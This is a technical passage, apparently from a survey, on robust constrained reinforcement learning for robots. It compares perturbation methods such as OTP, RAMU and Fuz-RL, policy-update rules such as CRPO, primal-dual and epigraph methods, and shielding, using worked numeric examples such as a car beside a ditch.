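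The same set can have a mild effect on quantities that the agent wants to keep high. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state where all future value is zero. The adversary's part of the target is then zero, and the robust update becomes an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. With $R=0.1$, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.891. This simplification doesn't work for costs, because a state with zero future cost is the best one for the agent.

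For most uncertainty sets, the worst-case model has no closed form. This is typically true of Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler sets, according to *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026). If the nominal model has a finite number of next states, duality can reduce the Wasserstein search to a finite convex problem, a result that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Yang. A walking robot, however, has a continuous state, and its buffer usually holds only one next state for each state and action. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) address this by first fitting a generative model of the transitions to recorded data. Queeney and colleagues' method, Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP), uses the recorded transitions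 directly.

### From altered models to altered next states

OTP uses the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{q:\mathrm{OTC}_d(\hat p_{s,a},q)\le\epsilon_{s,a}\},$$

where $\mathrm{OTC}_d$ is the optimal transport cost, the generalised Wasserstein distance. The function $d(\hat s',s')$, which prices a move from a nominal next state $\hat s'$ to an altered one $s'$, only has to be non-negative, zero from any state to itself, and lower semicontinuous, a mild form of continuity.

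The theorem behind OTP makes two assumptions. First, $V_c$ must be upper semicontinuous, $V_r$ must be lower semicontinuous, and both must have finite averages under the nominal model. Neural-network critics meet these conditions in the usual case where rewards and costs are bounded, because the critics are continuous and their values stay bounded. Second, a worst-case transport plan must exist, as it does whenever the set of possible next states is closed and bounded.

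Under these assumptions, the theorem states that

$$\mathcal T^\pi_{\mathcal P,c}Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p_{s,a}}\big[V_c(g^c(\hat s'))\big],$$

where $g^c$ is the function from states to states that solves

$$\max_g\;\mathbb E_{\hat s'}\big[V_c(g(\hat s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\hat s'}\big[d(\hat s',g(\hat s'))\big]\le\epsilon_{s,a}.$$

The reward version has a separate function $g^r$, which minimises $V_r$ under the same constraint. An algorithm can therefore take a next state that the robot actually reached and change it to a worse one, so it doesn't need to represent altered models.

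The proof puts a price $\lambda$ on transport. By a duality result of Blanchet and Murthy, the worst-case expected future cost equals

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{\hat s'}\Big[\sup_{s'}\big\{V_c(s')-\lambda\big(d(\hat s',s')-\epsilon_{s,a}\big)\big\}\Big].$$

For a fixed penalty on moving states, the adversary can treat each nominal next state separately, moving it to where the increase in cost most exceeds the penalty for the move. Queeney and colleagues show that the search over functions has the same dual problem as the search over distributions, and conclude that the two have the same value.

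### A gap in the theorem

That conclusion needs another condition, as the three-state example shows. The worst Wasserstein plan moves half of the crouched probability to fallen and leaves the other half. But a function $g$ must send every crouched outcome to the same place. Moving all 0.2 of that probability would use 0.2 units of transport, twice the limit, so no permitted function is more harmful than changing nothing. The search over functions therefore gives 12.5, while the search over models gives 15.5, even though both assumptions hold. The results differ because, at the optimal penalty of 30 per unit of transport, staying crouched and falling have the same penalized value. The proof uses only one of these outcomes for each state, but the worst-case plan needs both.

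When the possible next states are spread continuously, searching over perturbation functions closes the gap to the true worst case in the uncertainty set, because a function can move some next states and leave their close neighbours in place. The gap matters most when the dynamics are deterministic, as in all five tasks that Queeney and colleagues tested. Each action then has one nominal next state, and a function can only shift it by a fixed amount. The uncertainty set also contains models in which the robot nearly always lands in the nominal state but occasionally lands far away, for example on the ground. If future cost rises roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, and $d$ is a squared distance as in their experiments, a small shift every time is still the worst case. But if future cost rises abruptly beyond some point, the function search can miss the worst model and set the cost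 target too low. Giving the perturbation function a random number as an extra input would let it split the probability between several next states.

### The perturbation networks

OTP trains two small neural networks alongside the critics, $\delta_r$ for reward and $\delta_c$ for cost. Each takes a recorded $(s,a,\hat s')$ and outputs a percentage change for every coordinate:

$$g_\delta(s,a,\hat s')=s+(\hat s'-s)\big(1+\delta(s,a,\hat s')\big).$$

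This is the same formula as RAMU's, with a learned change in place of a random one. With the relative $d$ that Queeney and colleagues use, the transport cost of a perturbation is simply $\|\delta\|_2^2/n$, the average squared change over the $n$ coordinates. The cost network therefore solves

$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb E_{(s,a,\hat s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_c(g_\delta(s,a,\hat s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{(s,a,\hat s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\|\delta(s,a,\hat s')\|_2^2\big]\le n\,\epsilon_\delta^2,$$

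where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer and $\epsilon_\delta=0.02$. The reward network minimises $V_r$ under the same limit. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for large perturbations and raises its weight whenever the average is too high. It also clips every output to between $-2\epsilon_\delta$ and $2\epsilon_\delta$, or plus and minus 4 per cent.

One round of training goes as follows:

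1. Run the current policy in the nominal environment and add the steps to the buffer.
2. Draw a batch of 256 records.
3. Adjust $\delta_c$ to make the altered next states costlier, and $\delta_r$ to make them less rewarding, within the size limit.
4. Compute one cost target, $c+\gamma V_c(g_{\delta_c}(s,a,\hat s'))$, and one reward target, $r+\gamma V_r(g_{\delta_r}(s,a,\hat s'))$, for each record.
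5. Update both critics towards these targets, then update the policy.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 many times between periods of data collection.

Suppose a joint moved from 1.0 to 1.2 radians on a step with a cost of 1, and the cost critic's value at the recorded next state is 12. If $\delta_c$ outputs 0.04 for this joint, the altered angle is 1.208. If this change and the changes to other coordinates raise the critic's value to 14, the target becomes $1+0.99\times14=14.86$ instead of 12.88.

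The perturbation networks are used only in steps 3 and 4, after the robot has moved, so data collection stays the same. No adversary interferes with the motors, and the buffer contains only real transitions from the nominal environment. The networks affect the robot's behaviour indirectly, by making the policy more careful. OTP had the lowest training cost of the methods Queeney and colleagues compared.

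### One allowance for the whole buffer

The theorem gives each state and action its own limit, $\epsilon_{s,a}$. The algorithm limits only the average over the buffer, so the perturbation network can perturb some transitions more than others. The critic then learns a worst case for limits that the designer never chose and that change as the critic and the buffer change.

Suppose a given percentage change affects future cost ten times as much on one in ten transitions as on the rest. Without clipping, the most harmful update would change these sensitive transitions by about 6.1 per cent and the others by 0.6 per cent. Clipping lowers the first figure to 4 per cent and raises the second to 1.6 per cent. In the extreme case, the network could change a quarter of the transitions by the full 4 per cent and leave the rest unchanged.

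Concentrating the perturbation on sensitive transitions may help if those are the dangerous ones. But sensitivity here depends on the critic, and a change in the real dynamics, such as a heavier torso, also affects the other transitions. Queeney and colleagues note that exceeding the limit in practice only adds robustness. This is true if the total perturbation grows, but if the average is fixed, perturbing some transitions more leaves less perturbation for the others. They also mention that clipping could enforce the limit on each transition. For example, the algorithm could shrink any $\delta$ whose squared length exceeds $n\epsilon_\delta^2$, which would bring the method closer to the theorem.

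*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2019 method, Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, that, like OTP, limits an expected (average) Wasserstein distance.

### OTP and RAMU compared

| | OTP | RAMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the target estimates | Highest expected cost over models near the nominal one | Risk-weighted cost over a distribution of models |
| How it finds bad next states | Trains two networks by gradient steps | Draws five at random and sorts the targets |
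| Altered next states per record | One for reward and one for cost | Five, shared by both critics |
| Main settings | Average perturbation size (2%), clipping range, learning rates for the networks and the penalty weight | Average perturbation size (10%), risk level $\eta$, number of samples |

RAMU has fewer parts that can fail than OTP. If OTP's networks train poorly, their perturbations are less harmful than the worst case, so the targets are too optimistic. The two methods seem to need similar amounts of computation, since both took about a day per task on one graphics processor.

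Whether OTP or RAMU is more cautious in practice depends on the settings and the number of coordinates. In theory OTP is, because it guards against the worst model in its set, while RAMU guards against the worst reweighting of a distribution. In the earlier example with 25 coordinates, OTP's harmful changes sum to 0.50, while RAMU's five random sums average about 0.31 after weighting. With only four coordinates, OTP's figure is 0.08 and RAMU's is 0.12. The two are about equal at ten coordinates, since harmful changes add up in proportion to the number of coordinates and random ones only in proportion to its square root. Either method's level of caution is therefore likely to change when a designer moves it to a different robot, even with the same settings.

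### Fuz-RL: learned weights for different distances

*Fuz-RL*, published in February 2026, is designed to solve the worst-case problem without the search. It divides the uncertainty set into $K$ bands by distance, numbered outward from the nominal model. A *fuzzy measure* $m$ gives a weight to every group of bands. These weights needn't add up like probabilities, so two bands together may weigh more than the sum of their separate weights.

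The critic's target uses a Choquet integral, which averages values with such a measure. For the type of measure in the theory, the integral equals the worst average over all probability distributions that give each group at least its weight. For example, two bands with future costs of 10 and 50 might each have a weight of 0.3 and a joint weight of 1. The worst distribution then puts 0.3 on the first band and 0.7 on the second, which gives an average cost of 38. RAMU's sorted weights are the special case in which a group's weight depends only on its probability.

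The paper's main theorem is that this problem is equivalent to the worst-case one if the permitted distributions include the worst-case models. That condition is unlikely to hold in practice, because the method gives every band a positive weight. Each permitted distribution must therefore put some probability on every band, including the mild ones. In the example, no permitted distribution reaches the true worst case of 50. In the experiments, the method achieved 2.17 times the return of a min–max approach on a simple test system, which would be hard to explain if the two were solving the same problem.

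The implementation moves further away from the theory. A network computes the separate weights of the bands with a softmax, so they add up to 1. With that sum, the rule for combining them allows no extra joint weight, and the Choquet integral becomes an ordinary weighted average. The proof mentions a sigmoid instead, which would allow extra joint weight. Training also adjusts the weights to make the targets match the returns the agent observed, which rewards accuracy in the training environment rather than caution.

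The algorithm represents each band by adding Gaussian noise to the state five times. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first band, 0.2 for the second and so on. Ten bands give 50 altered states per record, compared with RAMU's five. In the cart-pole tasks, the pole is safe within 0.2 radians of upright, so the tenth band's noise, with a standard deviation of 1.0, goes far beyond the safe range. In tests, 5 to 15 bands gave the best results. One band left the risk high, and 25 reduced the reward.

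The main experiments added the method to three safe learning algorithms and tested them on four tasks using a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor. When the dynamics changed, the method reduced the share of constraint violations in 9 of 12 comparisons with the original algorithms, left it unchanged in two and increased it in one. Return rose in 11 of the 12. This is decent evidence that the method helps, but it may do so by making the critic smoother rather than by finding worst cases.

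The new method compares less favourably with RAMU than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the method had a lower risk in 52.8 per cent of 36 comparisons, but its results table supports that figure only if ties count as wins. The method's risk was lower in 16 comparisons, equal in 3 and higher in 17. When only the dynamics changed, its risk was lower in 4 of 12 comparisons and higher in 7. However, it earned a higher return than RAMU in 30 of the 36.

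### Searching for the worst case after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) moves the worst-case search from training to deployment. The agent has already learned a policy, a value function and several neural-network models of the nominal dynamics. At each step, it uses the models to simulate possible sequences of actions. After every simulated step, the algorithm pushes the predicted next state in the direction that lowers the value function fastest, keeping the total push within a fixed distance. One to three pushes were always enough. The agent then acts on the plan that does best under these pessimistic predictions.

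The push has an absolute size, so it can move a coordinate that did not change, which OTP's percentages cannot. The designer can also choose the size after training and change it without retraining. But the method relies on the ordinary value function, since no robust one exists. Simulating one step amounts to a single robust Bellman update. Longer simulations lack this guarantee, but they worked better in the tests.

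Simulated states can also drift into regions where the learned models are wrong, so the algorithm stops a simulation when the predictions of two of its models differ by more than a set threshold. On Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm, adding this rule changed the method's performance from worse than the unmodified agent's to better.

Herremans and colleagues tested the Reacher arm with altered damping and gear ratios, and Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, with altered torso mass and friction. They used five trained agents per task and 20 episodes per agent. In every test, changing the dynamics reduced return less with their method than with the unmodified agent. Planning without the pessimistic pushes often brought no improvement on Hopper, so the pushes seem to matter, but it accounted for much of the gain on Reacher. The size of the push also matters, since Hopper's results were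 stable for settings from 0.045 to 0.075 but worse at 0.12.

On a fast graphics processor, planning each action took about 0.015 seconds in Reacher with five-step simulations and 0.09 seconds in Hopper with 20-step simulations. The Hopper timing allows about 11 actions a second, but the chosen setting for Hopper was longer, at 40 steps.

The method has no cost constraint, so it can't yet replace OTP or RAMU in safe reinforcement learning. Adding one would require a cost critic, a second set of pushes towards higher cost, and a rule that rejects plans whose pessimistic cost exceeds the remaining budget. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a newer worst-case estimate with a safety constraint, but it limits the highest cost at any point in an episode instead of the total.

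## Updating the policy under a robust cost limit

Whether the critics learned from RAMU's weighted targets or from OTP's worst-case ones, the algorithm now has one critic for robust reward, one for robust cost and a single policy to change. With a finite number of actions, a common update is the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its critic value. A step that raises reward and a step that lowers cost are

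$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\propto\pi(a|s)\,e^{kQ_r(s,a)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\propto\pi(a|s)\,e^{-kQ_c(s,a)},$$

where $k$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot is equally likely to take a long or a short stride. The reward critic gives them 54 and 50, and the cost critic gives them 27 and 20. With $k=0.1$, the reward step raises the probability of a long stride to 60 per cent, and the cost step lowers it to 33 per cent. The algorithm needs a rule for choosing between these steps or combining them.

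### Switching and pricing

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) proposed a switching rule called Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization. Before each update, the algorithm uses the cost critic to estimate the policy's expected total cost. If the estimate is at most $B+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes one step to lower cost. RAMU and OTP used this rule in their experiments, with robust critics in place of ordinary ones.

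Primal-dual methods use both critics at every update. They maximise $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-B)$, where the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ is a price per unit of cost, and adjust the price as they go:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(J_c(\pi)-B)\big).$$

The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while it is under budget.

In a toy example of the two rules, the budget is 100 and the tolerance is 2. A reward step adds 5 to the cost and a cost step removes 10. A primal-dual step changes the cost by $5-10\lambda$, with $\beta=0.02$.

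| Update | Cost under CRPO | CRPO's step | Cost under primal-dual | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | Raise reward | 90.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | Raise reward | 95.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | Raise reward | 100.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 105 | Lower cost | 105.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 95 | Raise reward | 109.0 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 100 | Raise reward | 111.2 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 105 | Lower cost | 111.2 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 95 | Raise reward | 108.9 | 0.90 |
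| 9 | 100 | Raise reward | 104.8 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 105 | Lower cost | 99.8 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 95 | Raise reward | 94.8 | 0.89 |

CRPO reacts as soon as the cost passes 102. The primal-dual method's multiplier takes several updates to rise and several more to fall, so at update 11 the method is still lowering a cost that is already under budget. Xu and colleagues give this delay as a main reason for switching instead. Because reward and cost are linear here, the primal-dual cost keeps swinging between about 89 and 111. If longer strides brought diminishing returns, the swings would die down.

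CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those that were within the tolerance during training. For an ordinary CMDP, Xu and colleagues prove that both the loss of reward and the excess cost shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many updates. With function approximation, the excess cost of the primal-dual method they use for comparison shrinks only as $1/T^{1/4}$, so the same improvement takes 10,000 times as many.

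### Two worst cases and no right price

With a single transition model, fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, because $J_{p,r}-\lambda J_{p,c}$ is the expected total of a new reward, $r-\lambda c$. This doesn't work for the robust problem, because the worst model for reward can differ from the worst model for cost. The weighted sum then combines expected totals under two different models and has no Bellman equation of its own.

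Primal-dual methods also rely on strong duality, which means that the highest reward achievable within the cost limit equals the value found by maximizing the penalized reward for each penalty weight on cost, then taking the lowest of these maxima. An ordinary CMDP has strong duality if some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. The proof uses the fact that, under one model, any mixture of two policies' visit frequencies is the visit frequency of some third policy. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) notes that this can fail when each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case model, so a strictly safe policy no longer guarantees strong duality.

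*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample in which a robot is either working or charging. While working, it can carry on or try to charge. An attempt to charge fails with probability $p$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and a charging robot always returns to work at the next step. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each working step, and its discounted charging time must reach a minimum, which plays the same role as a cost limit. The worst model for reward is $p=0.25$, since the robot then leaves work most often, while the worst model for charging is $p=0.75$.

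Ma and colleagues set the minimum at 1 in their worked numbers, but no policy can guarantee more than $2/9$. With their formulas, a discount factor of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, the results are:

| How often the robot tries to charge | Worst-case reward | Worst-case charging | Reward plus $2.45\times(\text{charging}-0.1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
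| Always | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The correct policy is the one in the middle row, but no Lagrange multiplier selects it. Below a multiplier of about 2.45 the best policy is never to charge, and above that it is always to try. At 2.45 these two policies tie, and both beat the correct one. The duality gap is the difference between 1.755 and 1.727, which is under 2 per cent of the reward. Yet of the two policies a multiplier can select, one never charges and the other gives up 16 per cent of the reward. If $p$ were known to be 0.5, all policies would tie at a multiplier of 1, and the gap would vanish.

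*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* restores duality by letting the agent pick a deterministic policy at random before each episode. In the example, the robot meets the minimum on average and earns 1.755 if it always tries to charge in 45 per cent of episodes and never tries in the other 55 per cent, but few designers would accept so many episodes without charging.

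Even if strong duality held, policy-gradient training with a fixed Lagrange multiplier could settle on a local optimum far from the best policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows this by constructing problems with only two models, in which the reward gradient under one model cancels the cost gradient under the other. The shortfall in its theorem is at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, or about 19 at $\gamma=0.99$, where neither total reward nor total cost can exceed 100.

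### The epigraph method

Kitamura and colleagues therefore replace the price with a target for reward. For a target $y$, their method looks for a policy that minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

$$\min_\pi\;\max\big\{\,y-J_r(\pi),\;\;J_c(\pi)-B\,\big\},$$

where both totals are worst cases. If the result is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within budget and the method raises $y$; otherwise it lowers $y$. Each policy step follows only the larger shortfall, so the two gradients never cancel in a sum. In the charging example, a search between 0 and 2 accepts targets of 1 and 1.5, rejects 1.75, accepts 1.625, and closes in on 1.727.

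This reformulation is exact, but the original guarantee for the whole algorithm was wrong because it assumed that policy gradients always solve the inner problem. In April 2026, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, whose first author is also Kitamura, gave a three-state problem with two models in which gradient steps stay near a policy with a cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. It also proved that finding a near-optimal policy under several robust constraints is NP-hard, even with a finite rectangular uncertainty set. The 2024 paper now has an erratum, but its experimental results remain valid. On small random problems with five constraints, the method quickly found good policies within the cost limits, while multiplier-based versions sometimes found none.

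*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that does not search over targets. It divides the objective by a large constant, then minimises the larger of the scaled objective and the worst constraint violation. On four small problems, it ran roughly two to six times faster than the epigraph method. The guarantee that it finds a policy strictly within budget requires the optimal policy to have a safety margin of known size. The hardness result, which came later, makes this guarantee doubtful for problems with several constraints.

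### Switching and projecting with robust values

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), from Ma and colleagues, is CRPO with robust values. It also records the policy with the best reward so far among those within the tolerance, and returns that policy at the end instead of a random one. If the current policy violates a constraint beyond the tolerance, the algorithm updates it to reduce the violation, and if its reward falls too far below the best recorded, the algorithm updates it to increase reward. The published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged whenever it records a new best, so an implementation needs to add a reward step there to keep improving.

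RRPO's guarantee assumes that the robust critics are accurate and that each policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst-case model. The loss of reward is then at most of order $1/\sqrt T + c$, where $c$ is the largest total variation distance between two models' next-state distributions, and the excess cost has a bound of the same form. The term $c$ does not shrink with more training. An earlier version of the paper omitted it, and a discussion on the public review site OpenReview exposed the error. In a simulator without randomness, $c$ equals 1 whenever two models lead to different next states, so the guarantee provides little information about reward or cost on a heavier simulated robot.

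Robust constrained policy optimization, from Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, splits each update in two:

1. Estimate the worst model for reward under the current policy, and find the policy that does best there within a small distance $\delta$ of the current one.
2. Estimate the worst model for the constraint, and move to the nearest policy that meets an approximate version of the constraint under that model.

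The new policy has its own worst-case models, but the method approximates them with the current policy's, so each step has to stay small. Sun and colleagues bound how much the worst-case reward can fall and how far the constraint can be violated at each step, assuming that the algorithm can find models close to the worst case. These bounds are too loose to give a useful guarantee. With four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the permitted violation is above 400,000, while the discounted total can't exceed 100. The bound also grows with the number of actions, so it does not cover continuous motor commands.

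The experiments are more encouraging than the theory, though still few:

| Method | Largest test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epigraph | Cart-pole, in a comparison by Ganguly and colleagues | Much worse than their own method |
| Ganguly and colleagues' method | Cart-pole | Met the constraint; a robust version of CRPO did not |
| RRPO | Mountain Car with stronger gravity; HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner | Lower cost than ordinary CRPO on Mountain Car; better reward than a robust primal-dual method within HalfCheetah's energy limit |
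| Robust constrained policy optimization | Point Gather, a simulated collecting task, with added noise | Met the constraint, with much higher reward than two non-robust methods |

All four methods have run on continuous states, but only in simulation. For a walking robot, CRPO with robust critics remains the simplest starting point, and keeping the best policy, as RRPO does, takes little extra work.

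### Blocking actions with a shield

The methods so far change the policy but let it choose any action. A *shield* restricts which actions the policy can choose, both during and after training. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield for uncertain dynamics in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shield limits the probability of ever breaking a safety rule, rather than the expected total cost.

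The method samples every action in every state and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. It then computes $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the probability of a violation from state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as possible and the dynamics are the worst within the intervals. While the agent runs, the shield tracks how much violation probability is still allowed and permits only choices that keep the worst-case expected risk within that amount.

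Suppose the remaining allowance is 0.05. Walking slowly is always safe, but walking fast leads to an icy patch, where $\beta=0.2$, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The worst-case risk of walking fast is $0.3\times0.2=0.06$, so the shield lets the agent walk fast with probability at most $5/6$. If more data narrowed the interval to between 0.15 and 0.22, the worst-case risk would fall to 0.044 and the agent could always walk fast.

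Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe if the true probabilities lie inside the learned sets. The sets contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which was 95 per cent in the experiments. If the bounds $\beta$ are exact and the simplified states keep enough information, the shield also permits every policy that is safe for the whole uncertainty set. On streaming, gridworld and Pacman tasks, the robust shields met their safety thresholds, whereas shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often failed when data were scarce.

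The method has demanding requirements. The safety-relevant part of the problem must reduce to a finite set of states, and a robot with 25 coordinates, each divided into ten levels, would have $10^{25}$ states. The method also needs samples for every state and action, and the experiments used from 10 to 20,000 for each. The designer must know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. As with any set built from nominal data, protecting against a heavier robot requires wider intervals or samples from heavier robots.

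### When no policy meets the budget

A large uncertainty set or a low budget can leave no feasible policy. Under CRPO, every update is then a cost step, the estimated cost levels off above $B+\eta$, and no policy qualifies as output. Under a primal-dual rule, the multiplier grows without limit. With Ma and colleagues' minimum of 1, for example, the shortfall is at least $7/9$, so the multiplier would rise by at least $0.78\beta$ at every update. The epigraph method rejects every reward target. Robust shielding reveals the problem before training starts, because $\beta$ at the initial state exceeds the permitted probability. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples made the intervals too wide for any shield to exist.

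Slow learning can look the same as an infeasible budget, so the first test is to train on robust cost alone, without the reward. With one cost limit and a rectangular uncertainty set, this is a standard robust problem without constraints. With several limits, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* shows. If the cost falls below $B$, the budget is feasible and the problem is in the training, perhaps in the learning rates or the multiplier's starting value. If a neural network fails to get below $B$, that is weaker evidence that the budget is infeasible, since the network may have trained badly.

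If the robust cost stays high, the designer should check that the budget and the cost estimate are both discounted or both per episode, then measure the same policy's cost in the nominal environment. A nominal cost above $B$ suggests that the budget is too low for the task even without changed dynamics. If the nominal cost is well below $B$, the uncertainty set or the risk level is the more likely cause, and the designer should re-examine those before raising the budget. Confining the uncertainty to states where the simulator is unreliable may be enough, as it was in As and colleagues' three-state problem.

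## Why states absent from training may go unpenalised

RAMU and OTP both compute their targets from critic values at virtual next states, some of which are unlike any the robot has visited. If the critic's cost estimates for those states are too low, the policy update treats dangerous behaviour as safe. The designer gets no warning of this error, unlike when no policy meets the budget.

A hazardous state absent from training may go unpenalised because the chosen distribution contains no model that leads to it, or because the critic gives a low cost to the virtual next states that reach it. A better critic would fix only the second problem.

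### Reweighting cannot add a model

RAMU can reweight the models in $\mu$ but cannot add new ones, so if none of these models leads to a state, no mixture of them does either. For example, with $e = 0.10$, a model that changes a coordinate's movement by 30 per cent stays outside the ambiguity set, no matter how large $\eta$ is. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the method's safety depends on the user's choice of $\mu$ and $\rho$.

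### No record corrects the critic at a virtual state

In ordinary training, the next state in one record is usually the starting state of another. The critic's value at that state contributes to the earlier record's target, and the later record provides a target for that value, which includes the cost the robot incurred there.

The training data contain no transitions that start from a virtual next state. The critic's value at that state is used with the recorded cost to compute the target for the recorded state and action, but no cost from the virtual state ever enters training. Its value changes only when training on recorded states updates the shared network parameters.

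The network's estimates of future cost at virtual states are often good enough, because these states tend to lie close to recorded ones and a smooth network will be roughly right where the true cost changes gradually. The estimates may be far off where the true cost jumps, for example where a robot tips too far to recover or a wheel leaves the road.

### A car beside a ditch

Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 on every step it spends over the lane line, 1.6 metres from the centre of the lane. At 1.94 metres the verge drops into a ditch. A car in the ditch stays there, so its future cost is 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The road was dry during training. The car sometimes drifted over the line, once as far as 1.92 metres, but it always steered back. The cost critic therefore learned a future cost of about 15 for positions over the line.

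One record shows a swerve from 1.50 to 1.90 metres, with a cost of 0 on that step. With $e = 0.10$, the virtual positions lie between 1.82 and 1.98 metres. The table compares the correct future costs at five of these positions with the values from a critic that extends its estimate of 15 into the ditch. For brevity, the example ignores the risk of sliding into the ditch on a later step.

| $x$ | Virtual position (metres) | Correct future cost | Value from the flat critic |
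| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 1.972 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.12 | 1.948 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.03 | 1.912 | 15 | 15 |
| −0.05 | 1.880 | 15 | 15 |
| −0.15 | 1.840 | 15 | 15 |
| **Wang-weighted value** | | 73.7 | 15.0 |
| **Target** | | 72.9 | 14.9 |

If the road is wet and the same swerve carries the car 15 per cent further, it ends at 1.96 metres, in the ditch. The distribution's range includes this case, $x = 0.15$, and two of the five samples landed in the ditch, but the target is still 58 too low.

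A more cautious risk measure would not have helped. The weights add up to 1, so five values of 15 give 15 whether $\rho$ is the mean, the Wang transform or the maximum. A risk measure responds to differences between the values, regardless of how much data supports them. Five well-explored states with values of 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16 get a weighted value of 15.4, which is higher than the 15 for five unexplored states that all have a value of 15.

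The five virtual states are close together and a single network estimates the cost for all of them, so their errors will often be in the same direction. Errors that varied independently between the states would do less harm, because sorting gives the most weight to the highest values and would therefore favour overestimates of cost, making the target too cautious.

### A ditch out of reach

If the ditch instead starts at 2.10 metres, the furthest virtual position is still 1.98 metres, so all five samples stay on the verge and even a perfect critic gives a target of 14.9. Later steps don't reach the ditch either, because the car steers back at 1.98 metres and a change of at most 20 per cent cannot turn an inward movement into an outward one.

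On ice, the swerve might carry the car 0.65 metres instead of 0.40, to 2.15 metres. The car would then end up in the ditch, even though the theorem still holds and the critic is correct for the chosen distribution. With this record, the car passes 2.10 metres only if $x$ exceeds 0.5, so the designer would need either an $e$ above 0.25 or a separate rule for ice.

With its default settings, OTP uses perturbations of at most 4 per cent, so the virtual car gets no further than 1.916 metres and would not reach even the nearer ditch.

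### How low values spread

The low target for the swerve also lowers the targets for earlier states, because these depend on the critic's value at 1.50 metres. Suppose the swerve comes ten steps after the start of a bend, and the policy swerves on half of its approaches. The expected future cost at the start of the bend is about 6.7 with the flat critic, but 33 with the correct values. Since 6.7 is below the discounted budget of 10, the policy appears to have room to swerve more often. If swerving is faster, the next reward step will make it more frequent.

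In ordinary reinforcement learning, this kind of error tends to correct itself. A policy that exploits an underestimated cost visits the states where the estimate is too low, and the new data raise it. Here the new data come from a dry road, where the car swerves and returns safely. These data match the value of 15, so more training under the nominal dynamics does not help.

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, has a similar problem with actions missing from the data. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a standard method scored 24.7 per cent on the survey's performance measure, while two methods that keep value estimates low for such actions scored about 92 per cent. The survey attributes the gap to the standard method selecting overestimated values and building on them in each of 200 rounds of updates. The parallel with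 RAMU is only partial, because the standard method always takes the action with the highest estimated value, while RAMU's targets use actions from the current policy. But training also pushes that policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

### The same limit without neural networks

The problem remains even if an exact table replaces the neural network. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* proves this with a two-state example. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. It starts in the good state, and the nominal dynamics keep it there. The altered dynamics can move it to the bad state with probability $\rho$, the radius of a total variation set. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with nominal probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$.

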